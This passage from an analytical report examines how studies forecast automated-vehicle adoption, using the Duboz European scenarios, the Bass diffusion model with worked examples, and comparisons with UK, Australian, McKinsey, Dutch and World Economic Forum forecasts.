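Duboz and colleagues could reply that they never meant the interviews to decide the dates. Seven people, some from the team's own network, are a small sample to set against a whole literature. The baseline group includes one source that expects Level 5 after 2040 and another that expects full self-driving between 2040 and 2050, and 2045 is the middle of that decade. That makes 2045 a fair summary of the baseline group but a weaker summary of the literature, because the four sources they cite as doubting Level 5 before 2050 all date from 2020 or 2021 (though their appendix lists no Level 5 estimate for one of them). The newer studies and the interviews point the same way.

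They could also say that the experts had in mind something harder to achieve than the table requires. Some objections were that every vehicle on the road would need to be automated and that roads would need suitable infrastructure, but neither is part of the SAE definition. An expert who believed those conditions were necessary would give a late date. But if the interviewer and the experts understood Level 5 differently, the answers are poor support for 2045 as well.

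The last defence is that the study stops at 2050, so a baseline of "after 2050" for Level 5 would have been identical to the slow scenario. The researchers wanted three contrasting paths to 2050 for an economic calculation, and they designed the slow and fast scenarios to differ from the baseline. Still, readers would have learned from two identical entries that most of the people consulted did not expect the technology by 2050.

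The 2045 date seems to be a compromise between a draft that said 2040 and experts who mostly rejected any date before 2050. The Level 4 baseline of 2035 is better supported, because it is the midpoint of the experts' answers and none of the evidence strongly contradicts it.

### Stories written around the dates

The stories about investment, law and trust came after the preliminary dates. This is clear from the baseline story, which still has Level 5 arriving in 2040, while the final table gives 2045. If the dates had followed from the stories, moving a date would have meant changing something in the story, such as slower investment or a later law, but nothing in the story changed.

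The stories do describe real obstacles. In the slow one, the EU and its member states coordinate poorly, which is plausible because approval happens at EU level but traffic law is national. In 2024 the member states pledged to work together on the rules, a small step towards the baseline. Readers can therefore use the stories as a list of things to watch, such as whether visible benefits like fewer accidents win over nervous buyers, as they do in the fast story.

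But the stories contain no quantities, so readers can't work out how many years of delay incompatible laws would cause, or how much investment it would take to bring Level 4 forward from 2035 to 2030.

Later evidence can test the baseline story's claim that good experience with Level 3 cars creates demand for Levels 4 and 5. Two of the interviewed experts saw Level 3 as a transitional technology that Level 4 could displace, and four expected Level 2 to last. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the largest group of experts, 49%, expected the mass market for private cars to centre on "Level 2+" by 2035, meaning systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for certain periods while they remain responsible. If few people ever own a Level 3 car, trust in Levels 4 and 5 has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from riding in robotaxis. The baseline date of 2035 could still be right in that case,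 but the reason given for it would be wrong.

Researchers can also start from a story about the future. EPTA's *Expected impact of the deployment of Automated Vehicles in the EU* assesses policy options using three scenarios, European Leadership, Selective Strengths and Dependencies, and External Dependence, which differ in Europe's regulatory and industrial position. Like the Dutch study that crossed technology with policy, this approach allows for futures that differ in more than speed, such as one in which Europeans adopt automated vehicles quickly but buy them from abroad.

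### The journal version and the economic model

The study first appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal version, Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025), followed in July. Both have the same abstract, which describes the method and the three scenarios but gives no dates, so it is worth checking the preprint's dates against the journal's tables before quoting them.

Duboz and colleagues planned to put their scenarios into GEM-E3, the Joint Research Centre's model of the whole economy, in which a change in one industry affects the others. Norman, Weitzel and colleagues (2025), whose team includes most of the same researchers, published the results in September 2025. They added trucks, the sharing of Level 4 and 5 vehicles, and six ways people might change how much they travel. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Socio-economic impacts of automated vehicles deployment in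 European Union* (2025), they kept the three speeds, now called slow, medium and fast. Neither that summary nor the paper's abstract mentions a change to the arrival dates.

The economic effects depend on more than the deployment dates. Norman and colleagues find that when people share the highly automated vehicles, medium and fast deployment benefit the EU economy regardless of how travel habits change. Without sharing, the effect on GDP can turn negative if people respond in ways that increase energy use, congestion and collisions. Jobs increase in electronics and services and fall most in land transport, where companies need fewer professional drivers.

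## How does an arrival date become an adoption curve?

An arrival date fixes only one point on an adoption curve. In the European study, that point is the year when a level of automation reaches 1% of new cars. Duboz and colleagues got the rest of each curve from the Bass model, an equation for how a new product spreads among buyers. They gave each scenario an adoption speed as well as a date, so the slow path starts later and climbs more gently. Level 4 cars had no sales history, so their adoption speeds could not be measured from it.

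### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, set out the model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on the sales of eleven durable goods, where it predicted the timing of peak sales well. The model assumes a fixed number of people, M, who will each buy the product once. Some buy on their own initiative, and others buy because people around them already have. If F is the share of M who have bought so far, the chance that one of the remaining people buys this year is

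p + q × F

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance of buying without any example to follow. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier buyers draw in the rest. Multiplying the chance by the number of people left gives the year's sales:

new buyers = (p + q × F) × (M − buyers so far)

Suppose 1,000 farms will each eventually buy a driverless tractor, with p at 0.02 and q at 0.4. In the first year 2% of them, or 20 farms, buy one. In the second year F is 0.02, so each remaining farm's chance of buying rises to 2.8%, and 27 of the remaining 980 buy. In the third year 37 buy. Sales grow as long as the rising chance outweighs the shrinking pool of farms, then fall.

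A formula for F in any year comes from treating time as continuous. The share then grows at the rate

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Integrating from F = 0 at launch gives

(p + qF) / (1 − F) = p × e^((p+q)t)

and solving for F gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Sales peak when (p + qF)(1 − F) is largest. That expression is a quadratic in F, and its maximum is at F = (q − p)/2q, slightly under half the market. At that share, (p + qF)/(1 − F) works out to exactly q, so q = p × e^((p+q)t), and the peak comes

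ln(q/p) / (p + q)

years after launch. For the tractors this is ln(20)/0.42, or about 7 years. If p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch and fall from then on, which Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, a teaching note, compare to a blockbuster film.

### The curves in the European study

Duboz and colleagues kept p at 0.002 in every scenario and varied q. These are their values for Level 4, with the peak years that follow from the formula:

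| Scenario | Start | q | Market size M | Years to peak | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2040 | 0.26 | 146 million | 19 | 2059 |
| Baseline | 2035 | 0.335 | 111 million | 15 | 2050 |
| Fast, as printed | 2030 | 0.04 | 146 million | 71 | 2101 |
| Fast, probable value | 2030 | 0.4 | 146 million | 13 | 2043 |

The arrival date sets the year when the equation starts. First-year sales are p × M, which is 222,000 cars in the baseline, or about 1.5% of the roughly 15 million sold each year. This share is close enough to the 1% threshold. The baseline peak falls in 2050, the study's last year, so the baseline uses only the rising half of the Level 4 curve.

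The preprint's fast value of 0.04 for the imitation coefficient is almost certainly a misprint for 0.4. With 0.04, imitation would be weaker in the fast scenario than in the slow one, and Level 4 would still be below 3% of new cars in 2040, whereas the study's chart shows 41%. Running the equation year by year with 0.4 gives about 10% in 2035 and 45% in 2040, compared with 9% and 41% on the chart. With 0.4, the peak also comes in 2043, the last year of the period the preprint lists for fast Level 4. The same 0.04 appears for Levels 2, 3 and 5, so anyone reusing the coefficients should take them from the tables in the journal version.

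The match is rough in the other scenarios too. The same calculation gives 56% for Level 4 in the 2050 baseline, but the chart shows 64%. The researchers worked in a spreadsheet and don't explain how they made the shares of the levels add up to 100% each year. That adjustment may account for the gap.

The baseline q of 0.335 has little support. Duboz and colleagues chose it so that Level 3 would reach 8% of new cars in 2030, then used the same q for Levels 4 and 5. The baseline curve for Level 4 is therefore the Level 3 curve moved ten years later, with a smaller M. If Level 3 spreads at a different speed, the Level 4 curve loses its basis. Even a good fit for Level 3 would be weak evidence for Level 4, which is a different product at a different price.

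M also means something different here than it did for Bass. In the draft baseline, M for Level 4 was 221 million, about the number of new cars the researchers expected Europeans to buy between 2035 and 2049. After the interviews they raised M for Level 2 by 31.6%, which left less room for the higher levels. M for Level 4 fell by half, while q rose from 0.3 to 0.335. The share of Level 4 in 2050 fell only from 69% to 64%. From the final curve alone, an analyst couldn't tell whether it described a large market with moderate imitation or a small one with strong imitation.

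Duboz and colleagues acknowledge that the equation leaves out subsidies, marketing, competition and changes in regulation, and treats Europe as a single market. These simplifications weaken the link between each curve and its story. The fast story includes subsidies and favourable laws, but the equation has no term for either, so it can represent the whole story only as a higher q and an earlier start.

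### From new cars to cars on the road

The chart in the study shows shares of new cars. Adding Levels 4 and 5 together, they are:

| Year | Slow | Baseline | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 2035 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2040 | 1% | 7% | 49% |
| 2045 | 6% | 26% | 100% |
| 2050 | 16% | 70% | 100% |

In 2050 the baseline has 64% at Level 4 and 6% at Level 5, and the fast scenario has 12% and 88%. The slow scenario has no Level 5 cars by then.

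A simple way to turn these into shares of all cars on the road is to suppose that people buy the same number of cars every year and scrap each one after 20 years. The cars on the road at the end of 2050 are then the ones sold from 2031 to 2050, and the fleet share is the average of those 20 yearly sales shares. The chart gives only every fifth year, so the years between have to be filled in, here by letting the share grow by a constant percentage each year from one plotted point to the next. The averages for each five years are:

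| Years of sale | Slow | Baseline | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031–2035 | 0% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 2036–2040 | 0.2% | 3.7% | 28.6% |
| 2041–2045 | 3.3% | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| 2046–2050 | 11.2% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Fleet share in 2050 | 3.7% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

The last row is the average of the four figures above it. Straight lines between the plotted years would give 4%, 19% and 55%, but they overstate adoption in the years between because the early part of a Bass curve bends upwards.

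In the baseline, 70% of the cars sold in 2050 can drive themselves at least within set conditions, but only about one in six cars on the road can. In the fast scenario, every car sold from 2045 is Level 4 or higher, but the older cars don't disappear until about 2064. These results depend a good deal on the assumed lifetime of a car. If cars lasted 15 years, the automated share of the fleet in 2050 would be about 5%, 23% and 68% in the slow, baseline and fast scenarios. In practice, cars don't all leave the fleet at the same age, and if many of the automated cars are taxis, their share of kilometres driven could be well above their share of the fleet.

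### How much of the range comes from the dates?

Duboz and colleagues used the curves to estimate value added, the extra economic activity from making the hardware and software. For each year and level, they multiplied the number of new cars by the extra cost of the equipment, plus a 50% markup. The starting cost, estimated for the year when a level reaches 10% of new cars, is €3,579 per car for Level 3, €6,301 for Level 4 and €10,934 for Level 5. The cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, until it reaches 30% of the starting estimate. Value added from 2020 to 2050 totals about €950 billion, €1.5 trillion and €2.6 trillion in the three scenarios.

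The fast scenario's total is 2.7 times the slow one's, while its fleet share of Level 4 and 5 cars in 2050 is 14 times as large. The gap in totals is smaller partly because they also count Levels 1 to 3, which sell in large numbers in every scenario. The falling cost also narrows the gap, since twice as many cars at 80% of the cost bring in only 1.6 times as much money.

The preprint also describes the baseline's yearly value added as rising from around €10 billion in 2020 to €18 billion in 2050. That can't be right, since 31 years at €18 billion would come to only €558 billion. The chart's scale runs to €120 billion, so the second figure is probably missing a digit.

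The study doesn't separate the effect of the dates from the effect of the speeds, but the Bass formula allows a rough split for Level 4. The table shows the share of M that has bought by 2050 for each combination of the slow and fast settings, taking the fast q as 0.4:

| Start year | q = 0.26 (slow) | q = 0.4 (fast) |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 (slow) | 9% | 21% |
| 2030 (fast) | 59% | 94% |

Starting ten years earlier adds 50 points at the slow speed and 73 at the fast speed. Raising q adds 12 points with the late start and 35 with the early one. Averaged over both orders of making these changes, the date accounts for about 72% of the gap between slow and fast, and the speed for the rest. These are shares of Level 4 buyers, not euros, so the split doesn't carry over exactly to the value-added totals. Including Level 5 probably increases the date's share of the gap, because Level 5 cars arrive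 too late to be counted in the slow scenario's total.

Moving the start date by one five-year step therefore changes the forecast substantially. With the baseline q, 48% of M has bought by 2050 if Level 4 starts in 2035, compared with 83% if it starts in 2030 and 14% if it starts in 2040.

The third setting, besides the date and the speed, is the ceiling, or saturation rate. BITRE's *Forecasting fully automated vehicles and active safety, driver assistance and connectivity features* (2021), from the Australian government's transport research bureau, sets all three separately. In the European fast scenario the ceiling is 100% of new cars, so nobody in Europe buys a new car without high automation after 2045, even out of habit, a liking for driving or concern about price. An earlier study by some of the same researchers also varied the total number of new cars, and its estimates of value added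 ranged from €825 billion to €3.6 trillion. The newer study's top figure is lower, partly because the researchers now assume slower uptake and cheaper equipment.

### Borrowing speeds from earlier technologies

Nobody can measure p, q or M for a product before it goes on sale, and measuring them after launch takes years. Lilien and colleagues think four observations are enough to fit the equation, but warn that good estimates come only after the firm has made its main investment decisions. Massiani and Gohs (2015), in *The choice of Bass model coefficients to forecast diffusion for innovative products*, quote a stricter rule from earlier research that requires at least ten observations, including the peak, by which time there is little left to forecast.

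Forecasters usually borrow coefficients from a similar product. Massiani and Gohs studied how well this works for cars, planning to write guidelines for forecasting electric cars in Germany, but ended up warning about the method. The published values of q for vehicles range from 0.09, for first cars in Australia between 1966 and 1996, to 1.45, for the Toyota Prius hybrid in the United States. With p at 0.002, the peak would come 41 years after launch for the lowest q and less than 5 years after launch for the highest. The highest published value of p is about 2,500 times the lowest.

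Massiani and Gohs also tried to trace where the values came from, but some forecasters had cited others who cited a source the two couldn't find. Forecasters haven't settled which coefficient should differ between slow and fast scenarios. Becker and colleagues kept q at 0.4 and varied p from 0.01 to 0.025 in their American scenarios for electric cars, while Duboz and colleagues did the reverse.

Duboz and colleagues cite two sources for p = 0.002. One is this paper, which lists the value in its table of published estimates, and the other is the original study by Jensen and colleagues. Jensen's team fitted the model to Norwegian electric car registrations from 2003 to 2013 to forecast the Danish market, and estimated q at 0.23. Massiani and Gohs doubted that Norwegian values suited even Denmark, since whatever led Norwegians to buy more electric cars might be absent there. Duboz and colleagues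 kept the Norwegian p but replaced q, which is hard to justify because the two values were estimated together and depend on each other. The effect on the forecast is limited, though, because p affects the timing of the peak only through its logarithm. Halving p in the baseline delays the peak by about two years, and even a value ten times too high would make the peak only about seven years too early.

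Massiani and Gohs then fitted the model to German registrations up to 2014. When they estimated M along with p and q, the annual figures implied that Germans would only ever buy 28,383 electric cars, in a country with around 40 million cars. When they fixed M in advance, the estimate of p halved each time they doubled M, while q barely changed. For natural gas cars, q was negative for any plausible market size, which would mean that each buyer put others off.

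Hybrids gave the most sensible results. With M at 10 million, q was 0.26 from monthly data and 0.30 from annual data, and p was between 0.0002 and 0.0003. These values put the peak 27 and 23 years after launch, counted from the first few thousand sales. The European study's 15 years are counted from 1% of new cars. In a market of about 3 million new cars a year, the hybrid coefficients imply that hybrids took 8 to 10 years to reach 1%, which leaves 15 to 17 years from there to the peak. That places hybrids between the European baseline and slow scenarios. This is the best support in the German data for the study's curves, but it is not strong, because German hybrid sales had not peaked when Massiani and Gohs fitted the model, and they had to assume M.

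*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a textbook chapter, gives an average time to peak sales of 16 years for other products in developed countries. The baseline is close to that average, and the fast scenario, at 13 years, is only a little quicker.

How far wrong an analogy can go is clearer from electronics, where researchers can check the forecasts against sales. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new*, electronics products, took 23 products that reached American shops before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, and used their p and q to forecast sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They gave every forecast the correct market size, an advantage no real forecaster has. The typical error was still about 50% of a product's average yearly sales:

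| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| Averages from two published lists | 103% and 69% |
| One earlier product, picked at random | 69% |
| The most similar earlier product | 65% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Average of all 23 | 53% |
| The best earlier product, known only afterwards | 30% |

Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than picking one at random. Averaging several products helped, but using more than five or six added little. The borrowed values of q were also too low as a group, because imitation was faster among the later products. If imitation has also become faster for cars, coefficients from hybrids would make the curves for automated cars too slow. But cars cost far more than electronics and last longer, so the trend may not apply to them.

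The opposite error is at least as likely, because analysts usually borrow from products that succeeded. Lilien and colleagues call this a success bias and point out that little is known about the sales patterns of failures. Natural gas cars were on sale in Germany for years without imitation ever taking hold. All three European scenarios assume that imitation will take hold for Level 4, and they differ only in when and how fast.

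The date and the speed may not be independent either. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that consumer durables with a longer gap between development and launch had a lower p and took longer to reach peak sales. A Level 4 car that arrives in 2040 would have had a longer gap than one that arrives in 2030, so by this evidence it should have a lower p. Duboz and colleagues instead keep p the same and lower q. Both changes slow adoption, and the difference is modest. Lowering p to 0.001 in the slow scenario would move the peak from 19 years after launch to 21.

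An analyst can avoid borrowed coefficients by modelling the causes of adoption. Nieuwenhuijsen's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Diffusion of Automated Vehicles* (2015), gave each level of automation its own fleet, price, technical maturity and usefulness to buyers, and let these affect one another. In the main run, Level 3 cars dominated the market after 2040 and few people bought anything higher. When Nieuwenhuijsen added shared research and a technology fund, Level 4 and 5 cars came to market between 2025 and 2030 and made up 75% of it by 2050. In a model like this, a subsidy or research budget can change the arrival date and the adoption curve together. The European stories describe this link, but the Bass equation can't represent it. The model also needs more inputs, and Nieuwenhuijsen found gaps in the data for several of them, including research spending and what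 buyers would pay.

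## How do other studies of automated driving build their range?

Duboz and colleagues set their slow and fast dates to cover the spread of published estimates. Other teams used different rules, so the results are hard to compare. In the central case of a British government forecast, 26% of new UK cars are Level 4 or 5 in 2035, while the figure in the European study's fast scenario, which also covers the UK, is 10%.

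### The UK forecast

The British forecast has two editions, which build their ranges in opposite directions. Consultants at Element Energy and Cambridge Econometrics wrote the first, *Market Forecast for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), for the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The Centre, a government unit, wanted to know what vehicles at Level 3 or above would be worth to British industry.

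The consultants took their three worldwide scenarios from other firms' published forecasts. The high case followed Goldman Sachs and McKinsey's high projection, and the low case followed McKinsey's low projection. McKinsey later helped to set both ends of the range in the European study too. The central case came from a Boston Consulting Group forecast, which compared the falling price of the equipment with what American consumers said they would pay. That forecast made no allowance for regulation. To get British figures, the consultants then assumed that the UK would lead, match or lag behind the rest of Europe.

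For the second edition, Connected Places Catapult's *Market Forecast For Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, which appeared in 2020, the roles changed. The Centre drafted the UK scenarios itself with an internal model, and the Catapult and Element Energy checked them. The team then worked outwards from the UK to the rest of the world, using regional differences that Goldman Sachs had suggested in 2015. These are the shares of new vehicles at Level 3 or above in 2035:

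| Region and edition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2017 | 10% | 25% | 85% |
| World, 2020 (cars only) | 6% | 15% | 41% |
| UK, 2017 | 5% | 31% | 100% |
| UK, 2020 | 14% | 36% | 69% |

The worldwide figures for 2017 are rounded, and the summary of that edition gives 8% and 84% for the two ends.

Both editions describe the outer cases as "the boundaries of reasonable probability" for worldwide adoption. In three years the upper boundary fell by half and the lower one fell slightly. The authors explained that companies had introduced the vehicles slowly. Neither edition defines "reasonable" with a number, so readers can't tell whether the first range was a mistake or its authors always thought 85% very unlikely.

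Between the 2017 and 2020 editions, the low end of the UK range rose and the high end fell. The 2017 edition paired a slow global scenario with a UK that lagged other countries, and a fast one with a UK that led them. The 2020 edition no longer varied the UK's position and treated it as "the epicentre of CAV innovation and uptake", where CAV stands for connected and autonomous vehicle. It included three tests of this assumption, and in each of them North America catches up with Europe or overtakes it. None of the tests puts China ahead.

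The Centre also had an interest in the result. It sponsored the industry and drafted the forecast of its growth, and according to the 2020 edition, the government needed to know the technology's value to make a business case for supporting it. This doesn't show that the scenarios are too high.

The Catapult's central scenario was also one source for the 8% Level 3 share that set the speed of the European study's baseline, so that figure comes partly from the Centre's internal model. The same scenario has another 4% of new cars at Level 4 or 5 in 2030, when the European baseline has none.

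### Date, speed and ceiling

BITRE sets the arrival date, the speed of uptake and the saturation rate separately. It collected seven forecasts published since 2018 that ran to at least 2035, averaged them to estimate Australian sales up to that year, and extended the result to 2070 with an S-shaped curve. It excluded the highest forecast for Levels 4 and 5 combined as an outlier. It also used the lower of two projections by Todd Litman, and the consulting firm Deloitte's base case rather than its "disruptive" one. Each of these choices lowered the average. BITRE had reason to favour lower forecasts, since it found that many earlier ones had been too optimistic, but its base case is a judgement about the literature rather than a plain average of it.

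Unlike Duboz and colleagues, BITRE says that its base case is its best guess. It also rates its confidence in each setting:

| Setting | Base case | Alternatives tested | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 goes on sale | 2026 | 2031 | Moderate to high |
| Level 5 goes on sale | 2031 | 2026 and 2036 | Moderate to low |
| Speed of uptake | Rate implied by published forecasts | Half, double and triple | Moderate to low |
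| Saturation rate | 85% of new sales | 30% and 100% | Low |

BITRE gives no early date for Level 4, so its range is lopsided, like the one in the tractor example. The published forecasts agreed fairly well but had all been moving later, so BITRE reasoned that any surprise would probably be a delay. Australia is also a small market a long way from the carmakers. BITRE did not apply the same reasoning to Level 5, where it tested dates five years before and after the base date, while admitting that the early date was probably "quite optimistic".

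The saturation rate is the setting BITRE trusts least, because it depends on what people will want in fifty years. In the 30% case, serious failures put off most buyers. The cars then appeal mainly to buyers with a strong reason to have one, such as taxi and delivery firms or people who can't drive. In the 100% case, the cars prove so much safer that regulators ban the sale of new cars that need a human driver.

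BITRE then combined the settings into three scenarios, each with a story. The table gives the years in which Level 4 and 5 vehicles reach half of new sales and half of the fleet. The first six rows are the base case and the tests that each change one setting, and the last three are the scenarios.

| Case | On sale | Speed | Saturation | Half of new sales | Half of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
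| Base case | 2026 | Medium | 85% | 2047 | 2057 |
| Late introduction | 2031 | Medium | 85% | 2052 | 2062 |
| Low growth | 2026 | Half | 85% | 2051 | 2061 |
| High growth | 2026 | Double | 85% | 2042 | 2052 |
| Low saturation | 2026 | Medium | 30% | After 2070 | After 2070 |
| High saturation | 2026 | Medium | 100% | 2046 | 2055 |
| Barriers to broad adoption | 2031 | Medium | 30% | After 2070 | After 2070 |
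| Technological catch-up | 2031 | Triple | 85% | 2047 | 2057 |
| Society embraces AVs | 2026 | Triple | 100% | 2035 | 2044 |

"After 2070" is BITRE's wording, but with a ceiling of 30% the cars would never reach half of sales.

In the catch-up scenario, the cars arrive late because everyone takes great care to prove them safe. By then the laws and roads are ready and the benefits are easy to see, so people adopt the cars three times as fast. Sales and fleet both reach the halfway point in the same year as in the base case. But there are far fewer of these cars in the 2030s than in the base case, a difference that matters to a government planning for that decade and that the halfway years don't show.

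Most three-speed studies pair a late start with slow uptake, so they can't produce a scenario with a late start and fast uptake. Kohli and colleagues found that consumer durables with a longer wait before launch spread more slowly, which supports the usual pairing. But those products didn't need new traffic laws, so a delay spent writing the laws might affect uptake differently.

The gap between the catch-up scenario and "Society embraces AVs" looks oddly large. The two differ only in start date and saturation rate. In the single tests, starting five years later delays adoption by five years and raising the saturation rate to 100% brings it forward by one, so the scenarios should be about six years apart. They are twelve years apart for sales and thirteen for the fleet. Tripling the speed may affect the two scenarios differently, but the yearly figures in BITRE's appendix are worth checking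 before reusing these dates.

### Carmakers' plans

McKinsey based its 2023 scenarios for private cars on carmakers' announcements. In the base case, carmakers launch on schedule and a moderate number of buyers pay for the technology despite its cost. In the delayed case, launches slip again and few people buy. In the accelerated case, new models come out quickly and carmakers also earn money from subscriptions and pay-per-use fees.

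Carmakers have seldom met their announced dates, so a reader might reasonably treat the delayed case as the forecast. The shift towards Level 2+ in McKinsey's 2025 survey also supports this.

The scenarios can also be checked against McKinsey's 2021 survey of more than 25,000 people, in which about a quarter said they were very likely to choose an advanced automated feature in their next car. Two-thirds of that group, or about one person in six overall, would pay $10,000 for a Level 4 system that drives on motorways. Prices will presumably fall and habits may change, but the base case has 37% of new cars at Level 3 or above in 2035, more than twice that share, and the accelerated case has 57%, more than three times that share.

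In the accelerated case, most premium carmakers install the hardware for full automation at the factory and switch it on when the software is ready. McKinsey doesn't specify whether the 57% includes cars still waiting for their software. If it does, the accelerated case measures a different event from the other two cases, and part of the gap between them comes from that difference in definition.

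### The Dutch stories

Snelder and colleagues wanted scenarios for 2040 and 2060 that Dutch road planners could use, and they thought that varying only the speed of adoption was not enough. Scenario writers usually pick the two most important and uncertain forces and cross them, which gives four futures but leaves every other force in the background. Snelder and colleagues instead used a "switchboard", which works like a mixing desk with a slider for each force.

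The researchers began by asking experts what would shape automated driving. Twelve people from nine organisations replied and named 45 factors, many of them overlapping, which the researchers grouped into seven forces. Vehicle technology and government policy scored highest for expected impact, at 4.7 out of 5 each. The researchers ended up with ten variables, each with three possible settings, which gives 59,049 possible futures.

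The people who would use the scenarios wanted four. To choose them, the researchers drew a decision tree with the most important choices at the top:

1. Do carmakers invest in automation early, or only after 2040?
2. Do governments give basic support, or do they pay for roads and data networks that suit the cars?
3. Do cities restrict private cars and encourage shared ones?

In "Late transition", carmakers spend their innovation budgets on electric cars until 2040, and automation has to wait. In "AV main roads", they invest straight away, and by 2040 Level 4 cars can drive themselves on motorways and regional roads. "Car-topia" adds strong government support, and by 2060 private cars drive themselves everywhere. "Share-topia" has the same technology, but cities close some areas to private cars and people share vehicles instead. Four of the experts then estimated how common the cars would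 be, and the researchers used these shares of the fleet at Level 3 or above:

| Scenario | 2040 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Late transition | 10% | 40% |
| AV main roads | 25% | 67% |
| Car-topia | 40% | 75% |
| Share-topia | 37% | 75% |

Despite the sliders, the first three scenarios are close to a slow, a middle and a fast path. Snelder and colleagues write that "AV main roads" reaches in 2040 nearly the same situation that "Late transition" reaches in 2060, and that "Car-topia" in 2040 is nearly "AV main roads" in 2060. Only "Share-topia" is a different kind of future, but its fleet shares are nearly the same as those of "Car-topia", so the two would look like one scenario on an adoption curve. A city planner would still have to prepare for quite different streets in each.

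The experts' estimates don't always match the scenario descriptions. In "Late transition" there should be no vehicles above Level 2 on Dutch roads in 2040, yet the experts estimated on average that 10% of the fleet would be at Level 3 or 4. Their estimates were also lower than most published ones. The researchers preferred them partly for this reason, as they wanted a cautious basis for deciding which roads and networks to build.

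They then ran the scenarios through the Dutch national traffic model and found that faster adoption doesn't always have a larger effect, so the slow and fast scenarios don't mark the smallest and largest effects on traffic. Congestion rises by up to 17% in the scenarios where automated cars can't communicate with one another. With connected cars, which can follow each other more closely, it rises by between 1.5% and 11%, and the increase shrinks as these cars become more common. However, the model couldn't represent car-free zones or shared cars in cities, so it left out most of what makes "Share-topia" different.

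The study gives no probabilities, but four outside experts who reviewed it commented on how likely the scenarios were. They thought "Share-topia" more likely than "Car-topia", because Dutch politics currently favours fewer cars in cities. They found Level 5 by 2060 too optimistic, and some thought it would never happen. They thought "Late transition" might be too pessimistic about 2040, though they could also see why few people would buy the technology by then. The researchers still presented the four scenarios without ranking them by likelihood.

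### One forecast for each use

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with the Boston Consulting Group, forecasts private cars, robotaxis and trucks separately and handles uncertainty differently in each forecast. It gives no single range for automated driving as a whole.

For private cars the central figure is that 4% of new cars worldwide will have Level 4 capability in 2035. The Forum then changed one factor at a time, for better and for worse:

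| Factor | Level 4 share if it goes well | Level 4 share if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer trust | 4.5% | 3% |
| Prices | 5% | 2% |
| Technology | 7.5% | 1% |
| Regulation | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Readiness of the wider industry | 6% | 2% |

These are sensitivity tests rather than scenarios, and their effects can't simply be added, since the five bad outcomes together would take 11.5 points off a share of 4%. The Forum gives no case in which several things go wrong at once, but one bad crash could easily cause two of the problems it lists, by frightening the public and by leading regulators to restrict the cars. The true range is therefore probably wider than 0.5% to 7.5%, at least on the upper side, since the share can't fall below zero.

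The Forum measures robotaxi adoption by the number of cities with large-scale services. It counted six in 2024 and expects between 40 and 80 in 2035. The low figure assumes safety concerns and indifferent authorities, and the high one assumes strong public interest and active government support. The Forum gives no central estimate and doesn't define how many taxis make a service large-scale.

The Forum gives one figure for trucks for each region and type of route. It forecasts that automated trucks will make up nearly 30% of new sales for medium-distance trips between depots in the United States in 2035, and about 26% in Europe. Adoption is slower in China, though the Forum says it could match the other regions if the government made trucks a priority. The executive summary gives the American figure as "up to 30% of new truck sales", which readers could take to mean all trucks.

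Studies disagree about whether cars or trucks will be automated first, which a single range for all vehicles hides. The British forecast puts trucks eight years behind cars, because its authors expected heavy vehicles to be harder to automate. The Forum expects trucks on fixed routes to be far ahead of private cars, because haulage firms are short of drivers and save money when a truck can run all day. The experts in the Dutch study also expected trucks to be automated a little faster than cars. The Forum's order of countries also differs, with China first for private cars, then the United States, and Europe and Japan behind.

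The Boston Consulting Group appears in both the British study and the Forum's, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how the firm's view changed. The British central case of 2017, which followed the firm's 2015 forecast, had 10% of new vehicles worldwide at Level 4 or 5 in 2035. Ten years after that forecast, the Forum's figure for private cars is 4%. The two figures cover slightly different vehicles, but the firm has clearly become more cautious.

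### The rules side by side

None of these studies gives a probability for its range. BITRE comes closest, but it rates its confidence in the settings, not the results, and "moderate to low" confidence in a date doesn't give the probability that the date is right.

| Study | Event | Region | Rule for the dates or central case | Rule for the extremes | Probabilities given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
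| Duboz and colleagues | 1% of new cars at each level | EU and UK | Published estimates, then seven interviews | Dates chosen to cover the spread of estimates | No |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Share of new vehicles at Level 3 or above, to 2035 | World, then UK | One consulting firm's forecast | The highest and lowest published forecasts it used, with the UK leading or lagging | No |
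| Connected Places Catapult | Share of new vehicles at Level 3 or above, to 2035 | UK, then world | A government unit's model, which consultants checked | The same unit's view of what is reasonable | No |
| BITRE | First sale, then shares of sales and fleet to 2070 | Australia | Average of published forecasts, then an S-curve | Changes to date, speed and saturation, alone and together | No, but it rates its confidence in each setting |
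| McKinsey | Share of new cars at Level 3 or above in 2030 and 2035 | Not stated | Carmakers launch when they said they would | Carmakers launch later or faster, and buyers respond to match | No |
| Snelder and colleagues | Share of the fleet at Level 3 or above in 2040 and 2060 | Netherlands | No central case; four experts estimate the shares | Four combinations of investment and policy | No, only reviewers' remarks |
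| World Economic Forum | Level 4 share of new private cars, number of robotaxi cities, and share of new trucks, to 2035 | World, with regional figures | Separate analysis of supply and demand for each use | One factor at a time for cars, a low and a high case for robotaxis, none for most trucks | No |

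## How can disagreeing estimates be combined into one probability distribution?

The usual method is to ask each expert for a probability distribution instead of a single date, then average the experts' probabilities year by year. The P10, P50 and P90 of the result can serve as the fast, baseline and slow dates, each with a stated probability. None of the automated driving studies used this method.

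### Asking for percentiles

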